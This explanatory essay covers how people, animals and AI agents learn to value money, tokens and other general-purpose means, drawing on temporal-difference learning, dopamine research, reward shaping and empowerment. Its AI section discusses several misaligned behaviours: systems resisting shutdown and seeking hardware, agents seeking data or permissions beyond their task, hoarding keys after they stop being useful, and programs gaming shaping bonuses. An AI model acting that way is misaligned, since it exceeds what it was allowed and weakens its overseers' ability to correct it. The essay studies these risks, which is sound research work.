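# How people and other agents learn to value money, control and other general-purpose means

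## What does it mean to learn to want something because it is useful?

A learned instrumental preference is a tendency to seek something, which a learner acquires because having that thing has repeatedly led to reward. The desire for money is a clear human example. Almost everyone who lives among people who use money wants some of it, but nobody is born wanting it.

Money is too recent for evolution to have produced a wish for it that emerges with age, as sexual desire does. In *Money as tool, money as drug*, the psychologists Lea and Webley (2006) point out that money is only about 3,000 years old. That is roughly 120 human generations, too few for genes to adapt to it. They add that people from cultures without money soon begin to use it when they move to a place that has it. The wish for money therefore does not depend on having ancestors who used it.

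Most strong human motives, such as hunger, sex and parental care, steer people toward things that bear directly on survival or reproduction. Other animals have recognisable versions of these motives, and chimpanzees even have something like human politics. The desire for money has neither property, so Lea and Webley conclude that it is unreasonable to speak of a "money instinct". They think the desire draws on older human tendencies, such as trading and playing with objects. But something in each person's life still has to connect a tendency to trade with a desire for money.

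### Rewards, values and goals

The word "want" covers too much ground to be useful here, and researchers split it up.

A reward is the signal that evolution or a designer has built a learner to increase. Sweetness is a reward for a child, and the score in a video game can be one for a computer program. Learning does not set the reward, so no one has to teach a child that sugar tastes good.

A learned value is the learner's stored estimate of how much future reward a situation or possession leads to. The jingle of an ice-cream van is not itself a reward, and a child who has never come across one will ignore it. After a summer of ice creams, the same child may find it the most exciting sound in the street. Without rewards there would be nothing to estimate, but learners mostly choose according to their estimates. For example, people queue at a bakery, even though queuing is dull, because they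 expect to get bread.

An innate drive is a want that comes from the genes and does not depend on having experienced its usefulness. For example, people back away from a cliff edge even if they have never fallen off one.

A woman waiting for a bus to her sister's house has an instrumental goal, catching the bus, which she wants only for what it leads to. If she wants to see her sister simply for the sake of seeing her, that is a terminal goal, which some writers call a final goal. If her sister calls to say she is already on her way over, the woman no longer has a reason to catch the bus.

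A learned value does not fit neatly on either side of that last distinction, and an example from the psychologist Rigoli's *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) helps to show why. A person in a kitchen values chocolate at 10 and the fridge at 0, and opening the fridge produces chocolate with probability 0.9. Opening it is therefore worth 9, although the fridge itself is still worth 0. This is means-end reasoning, in which a person works out on the spot that something will help with a present goal. Without the chocolate, opening the fridge would immediately be worth 0.

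Now suppose that years of finding chocolate had attached a number to the fridge itself, say 3. The person would feel some pull toward the fridge before thinking about what was in it, and might still feel it for a while after the chocolate had gone. Rigoli calls a thing with such a number an "acquired incentive" and counts the number as part of the person's "reward function". Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error to increase a reward, more commonly keep rewards and learned values separate. The advantage of separating them is that one can ask which reward a learned value came from and whether the two still match.

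Rigoli argues that we store a number for the fridge because we usually can't do the calculation. A chess player cannot trace every line of play to the end of the game, and daily life branches at least as much as chess. Money leads to good things in most contexts, so a brain with limited capacity can save itself a lot of work by ignoring the context and just seeking money. The drawback is that we will still want money in contexts where it leads to nothing good.

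### Having options

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not, because most people say yes at once, with no bottle in sight and without calculating how a corkscrew might affect the rest of their lives. People also prefer being rich to being poor, healthy to sick, and free to imprisoned. On this account, all these preferences favour preparedness, since each preferred condition leaves a person able to do more things. Empowerment measures that ability, in bits, by how many distinguishable futures an agent can bring about through its own actions. An agent whose actions make no difference that it can perceive scores zero. The same formula applies to a person's bank balance, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the sugar around a bacterium.

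Empowerment describes the options a person's situation leaves open, whether or not the person cares about having them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which uses empowerment to assess how much influence a robot leaves to a human, states that the calculation scores the human's state and does not model what the human will do. So the fact that money raises empowerment explains why money is worth having, but not how anyone came to want it.

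### Innate, learned or reasoned out

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, doubts that people are born with a drive for empowerment as such, because no infant could work out which actions will leave it with more options. People nevertheless do a great many things that have this effect. In an exchange that followed, Byrnes offered three possible explanations for any one of them:

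- People have an innate drive to do it. Breathing is an example.
- People have done it before and have learned from experience that it eventually leads to good things. Checking the weather forecast before going out is an example.
- People have worked out that it will lead to good things, or have picked this up from others. Most people who take care to stay out of prison have never been inside one.

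All three explanations appeal to usefulness, so they are easy to confuse. An innate drive exists because the behaviour was useful to a person's ancestors. A learned preference exists because the behaviour was useful to that person in the past, and a reasoned choice is made because the person expects it to be useful in future. An innate drive goes wrong when the world has changed since those ancestors lived, a learned preference when the world has changed since the person learned it, and a reasoned choice when the person has made a mistake or believed bad advice.

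When someone learns from experience to want something because it is useful, its usefulness causes the wanting but need not be the person's reason for it. Someone can like money because it has been useful without having its uses in mind, much as a person can dislike a food because they got sick after eating it once, years ago.

All three explanations of why someone wants money can apply at once, as with a nurse who accepts an extra shift. She gets hungry and cold and enjoys company, and without innate drives like these, money couldn't buy anything that mattered to her. She has also been paid and gone shopping several hundred times, which has given money a learned value, so her bank's payday message now lifts her mood before she has thought of anything to buy. Part of the extra pay will go into a pension. She has never been old, so she can't have learned from her own experience what a pension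 is good for. A colleague explained it to her, or she did the arithmetic.

An observer who sees a nurse take a shift for the money can't tell whether she has reasoned about what money is for or has learned through experience to value it for itself. This is the main difficulty with the subject, and it limits what the facts about money can prove. Money is a recent invention and newcomers take it up quickly, which is good evidence against an innate drive. These facts are weak evidence for learning by experience over reasoning, since a neighbour can explain in five minutes what coins do. The speed, if anything, points toward explanation. To separate the two, psychologists use what they call a devaluation test, which here would mean making the money worthless. Suppose a government had just abolished the currency the nurse had saved. If she wanted the notes only for reasons she had worked out,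 she should lose interest on hearing the news. If the notes had acquired a learned value of their own, she should still want them to some degree after hearing the news, and that desire should fade with further experience.

Without such a test, we can look at what people report. Byrnes traces a personal liking for money to "experience using money to get lots of other things I like" rather than to an innate drive. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, disagrees with Byrnes about a good deal, including whether people are born wanting social status. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, describes empowerment as a common means to nearly all final goals and derives most human motives from it. But when discussing that essay, Cannell made an exception for things like money, which "we seem to pretty quickly intuitively learn the utility of". Their agreement is some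 evidence because they disagree about so much else, but it rests on introspection, and people are unreliable at reporting how they acquired their tastes.

The three explanations also overlap. Cannell describes planning as training the brain's stored values, so that a conclusion a person reaches often enough by thinking becomes a reaction that needs no thought. The nurse may one day feel uneasy about a missed pension payment without doing any sums. Imitation is even harder to classify. Rigoli argues that people sometimes take over another person's wants directly, so a child who watches a parent prize something may come to prize it too, with no belief about what it is for and no reward for having it. Byrnes's scheme groups learning from others with reasoning, which suits the child who hears that prison is bad and why, but is a poorer fit for the child who imitates.

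Money is still the clearest example, because people may want the other general-purpose goods partly by inheritance. Friends and knowledge are useful for almost any purpose, but very young children seek out company and joint activity in every culture that researchers have examined, and they explore new things even when exploring brings them no other benefit. An adult's wish for friends or knowledge is therefore probably part inherited and part learned, in proportions that are hard to measure. Pain motivates people to protect their health even if they haven't learned that health is useful. Social status is old enough for evolution to have shaped the desire for it, but researchers disagree about whether it did.

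Money also has no fixed appearance. Lea and Webley count coins, notes, cheques, credit cards and the memory states of bank computers as money, and these have no shape, smell or sound in common. The inborn detectors that biologists have found tend to be crude. Byrnes gives the example of a brain circuit that makes mice flee from birds of prey, which responds to little more than a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field. It is hard to imagine how such a circuit could detect a bank balance.

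### Why AI researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend them to pursue. One of its oldest worries is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents to seek the same useful means whatever their final goals are. The usual argument for it relies on reasoning alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the argument that an AI system with any final goal will tend to seek energy and computing hardware so as not to run short, and to resist shutdown because it can't complete anything while it is off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the idea attracts people who want to make predictions because they can say something about an agent's instrumental goals without knowing its final ones, provided that the agent is at least minimally rational in its choice of means. Such an agent would want hardware because it has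 worked out the consequences, in the way that a law-abiding person wants to stay out of prison.

An agent could also learn to want general-purpose means from experience. Suppose a company trains a system on thousands of different tasks, and in most of them the system does better if it first gets more data, more time or wider permissions. Getting these things would then repeatedly lead to reward across tasks that have little else in common, just as having money leads to goods of every kind. The system might come out of training with a general tendency to want them, even though nobody built that tendency in. It might then want more data even when its assigned task didn't require any.

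In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that systems fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer tasks could learn goals that conflict with human interests and carry over to situations unlike any in training. One of their examples is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in a toy environment, where an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed a key for each one. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth picking up. In the test there were more keys than boxes, but the agent kept competently collecting keys, even though it could no longer use most of them.

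Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only coincided with reward in training. The keys example involves one task and one kind of means, and an agent that hoards keys has not necessarily learned to value resources in general. But it does show that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. For anyone who has to correct an AI system, this is the important difference between the two routes. A system that wants more hardware only because it has reasoned that its task requires it should stop wanting it when the task changes, but a system that has learned to value hardware itself may not.

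How likely the learned version is in large systems is still a matter of judgement. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* covers the goals that a hypothetical future system named Agent-3 might pursue. It lists "proxies and/or instrumentally convergent goals" as one candidate, alongside the goals Agent-3's developers intended and reward itself.

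## How does value spread from a reward to the things that lead to it?

A reward often comes at the end of a series of steps, and the learner has to find out which of them helped. A rat looking for food in a maze may take a wrong turn long before it reaches a dead end. It could remember the whole route, wait for the result, and then credit or blame every turn. In temporal-difference learning, one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, the learner instead compares what it expected before each step with what it expects after it, and corrects the earlier estimate.

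*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), illustrates the method with a commuter who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. One day the commuter gets stuck in a traffic jam and, 25 minutes after leaving, expects to need another 25. The commuter can raise the original estimate toward 50 minutes immediately, without waiting to get home.

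The figure of 50 is also only an estimate. The commuter can still use a later guess to correct an earlier one, because the later guess draws on more information. They can then check the last guess against the clock at home.

The method works especially well when part of the route is already familiar. Suppose the commuter's office moves, but the new route joins the highway at the same place as before. The commuter already has a good estimate of the drive from there, so they only have to learn the first stretch. Similarly, someone who already values money does not need months of earning and spending before a new job seems attractive.

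### A lever, a token and some food

The simplest version of the method uses one rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the learner's present situation, and s′ is the next one.
- V(s) is the learned value of the present situation, and V(s′) is the learned value of the next.
- r is the reward that the learner receives on the way from s to s′.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
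- α (alpha) is the step size, also between 0 and 1, which sets how much of each error the learner corrects.
- The arrow means that the learner replaces the old V(s) with the result on the right.

The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is positive when things turn out better than the learner expected, negative when they turn out worse, and zero when they turn out as expected.

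Suppose a rat presses a lever and gets a token, which it then exchanges for food. The food is a reward of 1, and the rat gets no reward for the token itself. Both learned values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

| Trial | Error after pressing the lever | Lever's new value | Error after using the token | Token's new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
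| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, pressing the lever leads to a token that is still worth nothing to the rat, so the lever gains no value. The token then leads to food that the rat did not expect. The prediction error is 1, and half of it is added to the token's value. On the second trial, the lever gains value only because the token is now worth 0.5. After discounting, that is 0.45, and half of this is added to the lever's value.

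With more trials, the token's value approaches 1 and the lever's approaches 0.9. A light that always came on just before the lever appeared would begin to gain value on the third trial and end up at 0.81. Value fades with distance from the token, so a step ten places before it would end up at only about 0.35. These figures assume that the rat's behavior and surroundings do not change.

### Dopamine and surprise

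Experiments on animal learning inspired computer scientists to develop this rule, and in the 1990s neuroscientists found what looked like its error term in the brain. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the rule with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers had already linked to reward and addiction.

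In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

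These neurons behaved as an error signal should, because juice that the monkey fully expects causes no error and missing juice causes a negative one. A pleasure signal should have followed the juice every time. The light still triggers a burst because the monkey can't predict when it will come on. In the worked chain, the errors after the lever and the token also shrink to zero with training, and the only surprise left is the appearance of the lever.

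Schultz and colleagues also used the model to predict what happens when one light leads to a second and the second leads to a reward. A trained animal's dopamine neurons should respond only to the first light. If the second light then fails to appear, their firing should dip at once, before the reward is due. Likewise, a fully trained rat that presses the lever and gets no token has an error of −0.9 at that moment, although no food was due yet, so losing a means counts as a loss in itself.

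The rule also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has already learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The food arrives as expected, so there is no error to learn from. Something therefore gains value only if it comes before a reward that the animal doesn't already expect.

An error signal can also guide choices. Schultz and colleagues simulated a simple creature among blocks of three colours. Each colour contained a different amount of reward, and the creature stored one number for each colour. It could compare directions by looking around, because turning toward a better block produced a positive error and turning away from it produced a negative one.

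Recordings can show only that dopamine resembles an error signal, but later experimenters used light to switch dopamine neurons on and off in genetically altered animals. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) highlights an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues activated these neurons in rats during a blocking procedure. The rats then learned about the redundant cue, which blocking normally prevents. When other researchers briefly silenced the neurons, the effect was like that of a disappointing outcome. Studies across species and recording methods have also found that dopamine resembles an error signal. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which monkeys' dopamine responses matched both the size and the timing of the calculated errors.

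### Learning with no reward present

Psychologists have known since Pavlov that animals can learn from a valued thing even when no reward follows, as we would expect if a learned value can stand in for a reward. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a tone leads to food. It then repeatedly sees a light followed by the tone, without food, and comes to respond to the light as well. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* (Seitz, Blaisdell and Sharpe, 2021) reports that researchers have found the effect in animals from sea slugs to humans.

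The update rule predicts this effect, and also predicts that it will not last. If a rat whose token is worth the full 1 sees a new light followed by the token, but gets no food, the light's value jumps from 0 to 0.45. The token's value drops to 0.5 because no food followed it. A second pairing leaves the light at 0.45 and cuts the token to 0.25. From the third pairing on, the light loses value too, and without food both values keep falling toward 0.

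The experiments that Seitz and colleagues review mostly suggest that the light acquires a value of its own, rather than simply reminding the animal of the tone, and the tone of food. Rizley and Rescorla played the tone alone until their animals responded less to it, yet the animals responded to the light as strongly as ever. Holland and Rescorla made the food unattractive, which weakened the response to the tone but not to the light. The light's value apparently no longer depended on the tone or the food that it came from. Attempts to repeat Rizley and Rescorla's result in people have had mixed success.

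Reversing the order of training gives a different result. In sensory preconditioning, the animal is first exposed to the light followed by the tone, when neither means anything to it, and later learns that the tone leads to food. It then treats the light as a sign of food too, but stops responding this way if the food becomes unattractive. This is what we would expect if the animal links the light to the tone and the tone to food.

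Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested whether rats would work for preconditioned cues. The rats worked to turn on a cue that had come directly before food, and also for a second-order cue, but not for a preconditioned one. A rat can evidently know that a cue leads to food without coming to value the cue itself.

### What later work has disputed

Researchers agree that dopamine neurons often behave like an error signal, but they disagree about how much of the neurons' behaviour the simple rule explains and what dopamine helps the brain learn.

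In simple versions of the rule, growing expectation should strengthen the response to a cue and weaken the response to the reward at the same time. But *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that, in mice that learned to associate odours with rewards, the response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the odour took weeks of training to develop.

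A larger difficulty is that the worked chain simply sets α at 0.5. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before sugar water. Some mice waited 60 seconds between trials, and others waited 600. The first group needed about 94 trials to learn, and the second needed about 9. Total training time was therefore about the same, so ten times as many trials per hour did not make the mice learn sooner. The dopamine response to the tone likewise emerged after about 36 trials in the first group and 4 in the second.

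Making α proportional to the time between rewards could fix the rule, but nothing in the rule justifies doing so. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which animals learn backwards, with each reward prompting the animal to register what came before it. The animal then uses how often rewards and cues occur to turn this memory into a prediction.

The two accounts differ on how an animal loses a learned value. According to the backward-looking model, a cue that no longer leads to reward can stop affecting behaviour while the memory behind it remains intact. The animal loses the memory only when it receives rewards that the cue did not precede. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in mice that had learned that either of two tones could lead to sugar water. For one group, the experimenters played the first tone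 without reward until the mice stopped responding to it. When the rewards returned, these mice recovered the response within a few trials. A second group had the same unrewarded trials mixed with rewarded trials of the other tone. These mice relearned the response about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 percent never relearned it. If this holds for other rewards, a person who has stopped acting on a taste for something useless may still keep the memory behind it until they get what they wanted in some other way.

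Some versions of the error theory also allow for dormant memories, because they assume that animals store separate lessons for different hidden contexts. Jeong and colleagues therefore gave another group the unrewarded trials first and paired the other tone with rewards on later days. Relearning was still slow, which counts against the idea that the context during the unrewarded trials had determined what happened to the memory.

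The finding that is hardest to fit into the rule comes from *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020). The experimenters activated rats' dopamine neurons as one neutral cue gave way to another. If dopamine adds value to whatever came before it, the rats should then have worked for the first cue. They did not, although they did work for a cue that the experimenters had paired with food. The rats had instead learned that the first cue led to the second, so when the second later came to predict food, they looked for food on the first cue as well. The stimulation was strong enough to matter to the rats, since they would press a lever to receive it.

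Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably in transition, and that researchers will either substantially improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it. That would change the explanation of how learned values arise in the brain, but not the behavioural results, which show that rats work for a cue connected to food only through another cue.

### When the food becomes worthless

The rat in the worked chain stores one number for the lever and another for the token. Researchers call this kind of learner model-free. A model-based learner instead stores a model of how its world works, in which the lever gives a token, the token buys food, and the food is worth 1. It can calculate the lever's value from this model whenever it needs to, which is the means-end reasoning described in the previous section.

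The two behave alike until something changes. Suppose an experimenter makes the food worthless after the third trial, say by pairing it with illness in another cage with no lever or token.

If the learner with a model knows that the food is now worth 0, it calculates that the token is worth 0 and therefore that the lever is too, so it has no reason to press the lever again.

The learner with stored values still has 0.875 for the token and 0.45 for the lever, so it presses. The next few trials go as follows:

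| Worthless meals so far | Lever's value | Token's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.055 |

After the first worthless meal, the rat values the lever more than it did before. The lever's value was still lower than the token's, and the rat gets the token before it finds out about the food, so the lever's value rises. It falls below its starting point only after the third worthless meal. A learner of this kind can briefly value a means more after the end has become worthless.

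Experimenters usually leave out the food to keep the animal from relearning during the test. A later section covers what this devaluation test can show about learned and innate wants.

Brains seem to use both stored and calculated values, and dopamine is not tied exclusively to either. Sadacca et al., in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons responded similarly to cues that had come directly before rewards and to cues that the rats had to infer were connected with reward. Dudhabhate and Costa also cite evidence that making a particular reward less attractive immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, whereas a stored value would change only after further experience.

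A learner can also combine the two methods in a single decision. Chess programs have long looked some moves ahead and then applied a stored estimate to the position they reach. A rat would do the same if it planned how to get the token and then used the stored value of 0.875. It could plan very well without ever considering what the token was for. People who plan carefully for a higher salary may sometimes likewise fail to consider what the money is for.

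### Finding out what you want now

A learner with a perfect model of the chain that leads to food still has to assign the food a value. Hunger does not set that value automatically, at least in rats working at a lever. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, reports that these rats did not immediately value food less when their stomachs were full.

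Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made them less hungry and tested them without giving any pellets. The rats pressed about as much as before, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry. Rats without this experience apparently still valued the pellets as they had when hungry. This is called incentive learning, in which an animal must experience an outcome in a new state of need before that state changes how much it wants the outcome.

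The effect also works in the other direction. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes another experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, in which rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially satisfying then. Rats without that experience did not act as though they knew this when they were thirsty.

In the worked chain, suppose a fully trained, model-based rat has a full stomach but has only ever eaten this food when hungry. It uses the old value of 1 for the food, calculates 0.9 for the lever, and presses. Then it eats a pellet and finds that it doesn't much want it. If this lowers the food's value to 0.1, the next calculation gives 0.09 for the lever. The rat has to eat the food while full to learn its lower value, but one meal is enough to correct the whole chain. A rat with stored values would have to pass the lower value back one step at a time.

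The salt experiment in that comparison, by Robinson and Berridge, seems to contradict all this. A stick popped out whenever the rats were about to get a spray of very salty water. The experimenters then gave the rats an injection that made them crave salt for the first time. Almost at once, the rats ran to the stick and gnawed at it. There was no spray this time, so they had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good.

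The two experiments may involve different systems. The salt rats approached a signal, and bodily needs may be able to alter that response directly. The rats at the lever were performing a learned action to get an outcome, and the value of that outcome may need to be updated through experience. Whether or not this explanation is right, we can't assume that an animal's wants change as soon as its needs do.

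A single error signal makes this worse because it carries no information about which need a reward met. Schultz and colleagues warned that, in their own model, a learner with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

### Can a designer reward the means?

A program that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may learn very slowly, because at first it almost never reaches the end. Designers therefore often add bonuses for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The program may then learn to collect the bonuses instead of completing the task.

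This can happen even in the worked chain. Suppose a designer gives a program a reward of 0.3 each time it gets a token, the program can throw a token away and return to the lever, and eating the food ends the session. Getting one token and exchanging it is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Getting tokens and throwing them away forever is worth 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.81² + …, or about 1.58, so the best plan is now to never eat the food.

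Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every situation a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) stays the same whatever potentials the designer chooses.

We can see why by setting the potentials equal to the rat's learned values after three trials, which were 0.45 for the lever and 0.875 for the token, and using 0 for the end of the session. Getting a token now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.875 − 0.45, or about 0.34, which is a little more than before. But the program loses this bonus when it gives up the token, because exchanging it for food subtracts 0.875 from its reward and throwing it away subtracts 0.47.

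Over a whole session, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these potentials cancel. Only the starting potential is left to subtract, and it is the same for every plan. The total for the plan that ends in eating falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the total for collecting tokens forever falls from 0 to −0.45, so eating is still better by 0.9.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lacked this form. In one case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a bonus for moving toward its destination but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in loops and collect the bonus repeatedly.

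*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the task. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. For a designer who knows the task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the changes to the reward that preserve the best policies.

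Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its stored values. Giving a new program the bonuses above is therefore equivalent to starting it with the values the rat had after three trials.

The error in the original rule, which is the reward plus γV(s′) − V(s), already contains the right form. A learner registers a gain when it gets a token, and when it spends the token, the token's value is subtracted from the reward of the food. Valuing the token can therefore speed up learning without making the token a goal in its own right. If the token instead became a permanent source of reward, like the fixed bonus of 0.3, nothing would be subtracted later to offset that reward, and the learner's goals would have changed.

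The theorem covers only the best policy for a given reward. It doesn't guarantee that a learner will find that policy or behave sensibly while learning. It also doesn't help a learner whose stored values are out of date, as the rat's were when its food became worthless.

In practice, many designers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses. Without the guarantee, these bonuses can change what the robot ends up doing.

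## Why would the same few things become valuable whatever the goal?

The rat in the previous section only ever wanted food. Most learners' goals change, and something that helps with today's goal may be useless tomorrow. If a learner keeps only one value for each thing, that value becomes an average over all the goals the learner has had. Something that helps with every goal gets a high average, even if for each goal there was something else that would have helped slightly more.

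### One number for many goals

Suppose a traveller takes one item out of her bag each morning without looking, and then finds out what she needs that day. She is equally likely to need bread, medicine or a bus ride. An item that meets the need brings a reward of 1, and the wrong item brings nothing because she can't exchange it. She may also take out a coin, which buys any of the three at a 10 percent loss and so brings 0.9 whatever she needs.

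She stores one number for each item and keeps no record of what she needed when she had it. At the end of the day she corrects that number:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V_g(s) − V(s)]

Here s is the item, g is the day's goal, and V_g(s) is what the item turned out to be worth for that goal. This is the update rule from the previous section, except that she waits for the day's result instead of relying on a later estimate.

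Suppose bread currently has a value of 1/3 and α is 0.1. If she needs bread that day, the value rises by about 0.067. If she needs something else, it falls by about 0.033, but this happens twice as often, so on average the rises and falls cancel out. From any other starting point the value drifts toward 1/3, because the average change is α times the gap between the item's average worth and its stored value. The drift stops when the stored value is

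V̄(s) = E_g[V_g(s)]

where E_g means the average over goals, each weighted by how often she has that goal while holding s. Bread therefore hovers around 1/3, and the coin settles at 0.9. She comes to prefer the coin, although bread is better than a coin on every day that she needs bread.

Travellers with different needs end up with different values for everything except the coin:

| What the traveller needs | Bread | Medicine | Bus ticket | Coin |
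|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Medicine on 60% of days | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Bread on 94% of days | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

This is the basic reason learners with little else in common come to value the same few things. The coin is worth less than the best specific item only in the last row, where a single need has a probability above 0.9. Its advantage grows with the range of needs. With ten equally likely needs, each specific item averages 0.1, so the coin would still be worth more if the shops took 80 percent of its value.

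Preferring the coin makes sense for someone who has to choose before she knows what she needs. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes an AI system in the same position, because a human will tell it its objective only later. It does best by maximising its expected performance over the objectives it might be given. But the traveller keeps using the same number after she knows her goal. If she is hungry and someone offers her bread or a coin, she takes the coin and loses a tenth of what she could have had, or all of it if the shops are closed.

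The result is exact here because she waits to see how each day turns out. A temporal-difference learner, which doesn't wait, can miss the coin's advantage. Suppose buying a loaf and eating it are separate steps, and the traveller buys half of her loaves and finds the other half by chance. She always needs the loaves she buys but needs only a third of the ones she finds, so her single value for bread settles at 2/3. The coin gets its value from the things it buys, so it can't rise above 2/3, and the loss on the exchange makes its value lower than bread's. She would avoid this mistake if she stored separate values for bread when she is hungry and when she isn't.

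### When no general preference forms

A learner with narrow goals has no reason to prefer a coin to the thing it needs. If it only ever needs bread, bread is worth 1 and the coin 0.9. It can still learn to value a means to its one goal, as the agent that hoarded keys did, but it won't learn to value things for their usefulness toward other goals.

A general preference can also fail to form if the learner's goals conflict over a resource. Imagine an AI assistant with three equally common kinds of task. Using the company's budget brings a reward of 0.9 in two of them and a penalty of 1.8 in the third, which is to save the company money. The average is (0.9 + 0.9 − 1.8)/3 = 0, so an assistant that stores only one value for using the budget across all tasks would be indifferent to it, even during tasks where spending helps.

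The most important exception is a learner that knows its current goal and keeps a separate set of values for each goal. Researchers call these goal-conditioned values and write them as V(s, g). When the goal is bread, such a learner values bread at 1, the coin at 0.9 and medicine at 0, so it takes the coin only if bread isn't available. It stores no value for the coin that is independent of its goal. An AI system that receives its task as a written instruction could in principle work this way.

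Separate values still have something in common, though. We can split each of them into the average over goals and a correction for the particular goal:

V(s, g) = V̄(s) + [V(s, g) − V̄(s)]

For bread, the average is 1/3 and the correction is either +2/3 or −1/3. For the coin, the average is 0.9 and the correction is always 0. A learner that stores its values in a separate table for each goal has no estimate for a goal it has never had before. A neural network that takes the goal as an input has to produce some estimate, and if it can't tell how the new goal differs from the old ones, the average is a reasonable guess. The network would then value the coin at 0.9, even though coins might not serve the new goal.

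*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) credits Foster and Dayan (2002) and Schaul and colleagues (2015), among others, with noticing that values for different goals carry information about the environment. Schaul and colleagues trained a system to learn regularities across such values, which suggests that some situations are valuable for many goals. A learner that is told its goal therefore doesn't need a general preference, but it may still form one.

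### Counting futures instead of rewards

Empowerment measures how useful a situation is without mentioning rewards at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced it in 2005 by treating an agent as someone sending messages to its own future self. The agent's actions are the message, and what it later perceives is the signal that arrives. Engineers call the most information that a channel can carry its capacity, and empowerment is the capacity of this one:

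Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

- A is a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the agent perceives after the last of them.
- I(A; S′) is the mutual information, which is how many bits the perception reveals about which actions the agent took.
- p(a) is how often the agent takes each sequence. The formula uses whichever mixture gives the highest result.

If each action always has the same result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. A traveller with a coin can buy bread, medicine or a bus ride, so her empowerment is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. If she instead has a loaf that she can't exchange, only one result is possible, so her empowerment is log₂1, or 0 bits.

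When results are uncertain, we can't measure empowerment just by counting them. Suppose the shopkeeper gets the traveller's order right 80 percent of the time and otherwise hands over one of the other two things at random. The traveller's empowerment falls to 0.66 bits, less than half its earlier value, while the coin's average value falls only from 0.9 to 0.72. If the shopkeeper ignores her order and picks at random, her empowerment is zero, although she may still get any of the three things.

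Klyubin and colleagues measured the empowerment of a simulated agent in an open grid. The agent could reach 61 cells in five moves, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits wherever it stood. A fixed box blocked some of its paths, so its empowerment fell slightly when it was close to the box. When the agent could push the box, being near it raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now also choose where the box ended up. This increase occurred only if the agent could perceive the box. The formula needed no definition of a box and no information about whether boxes were good.

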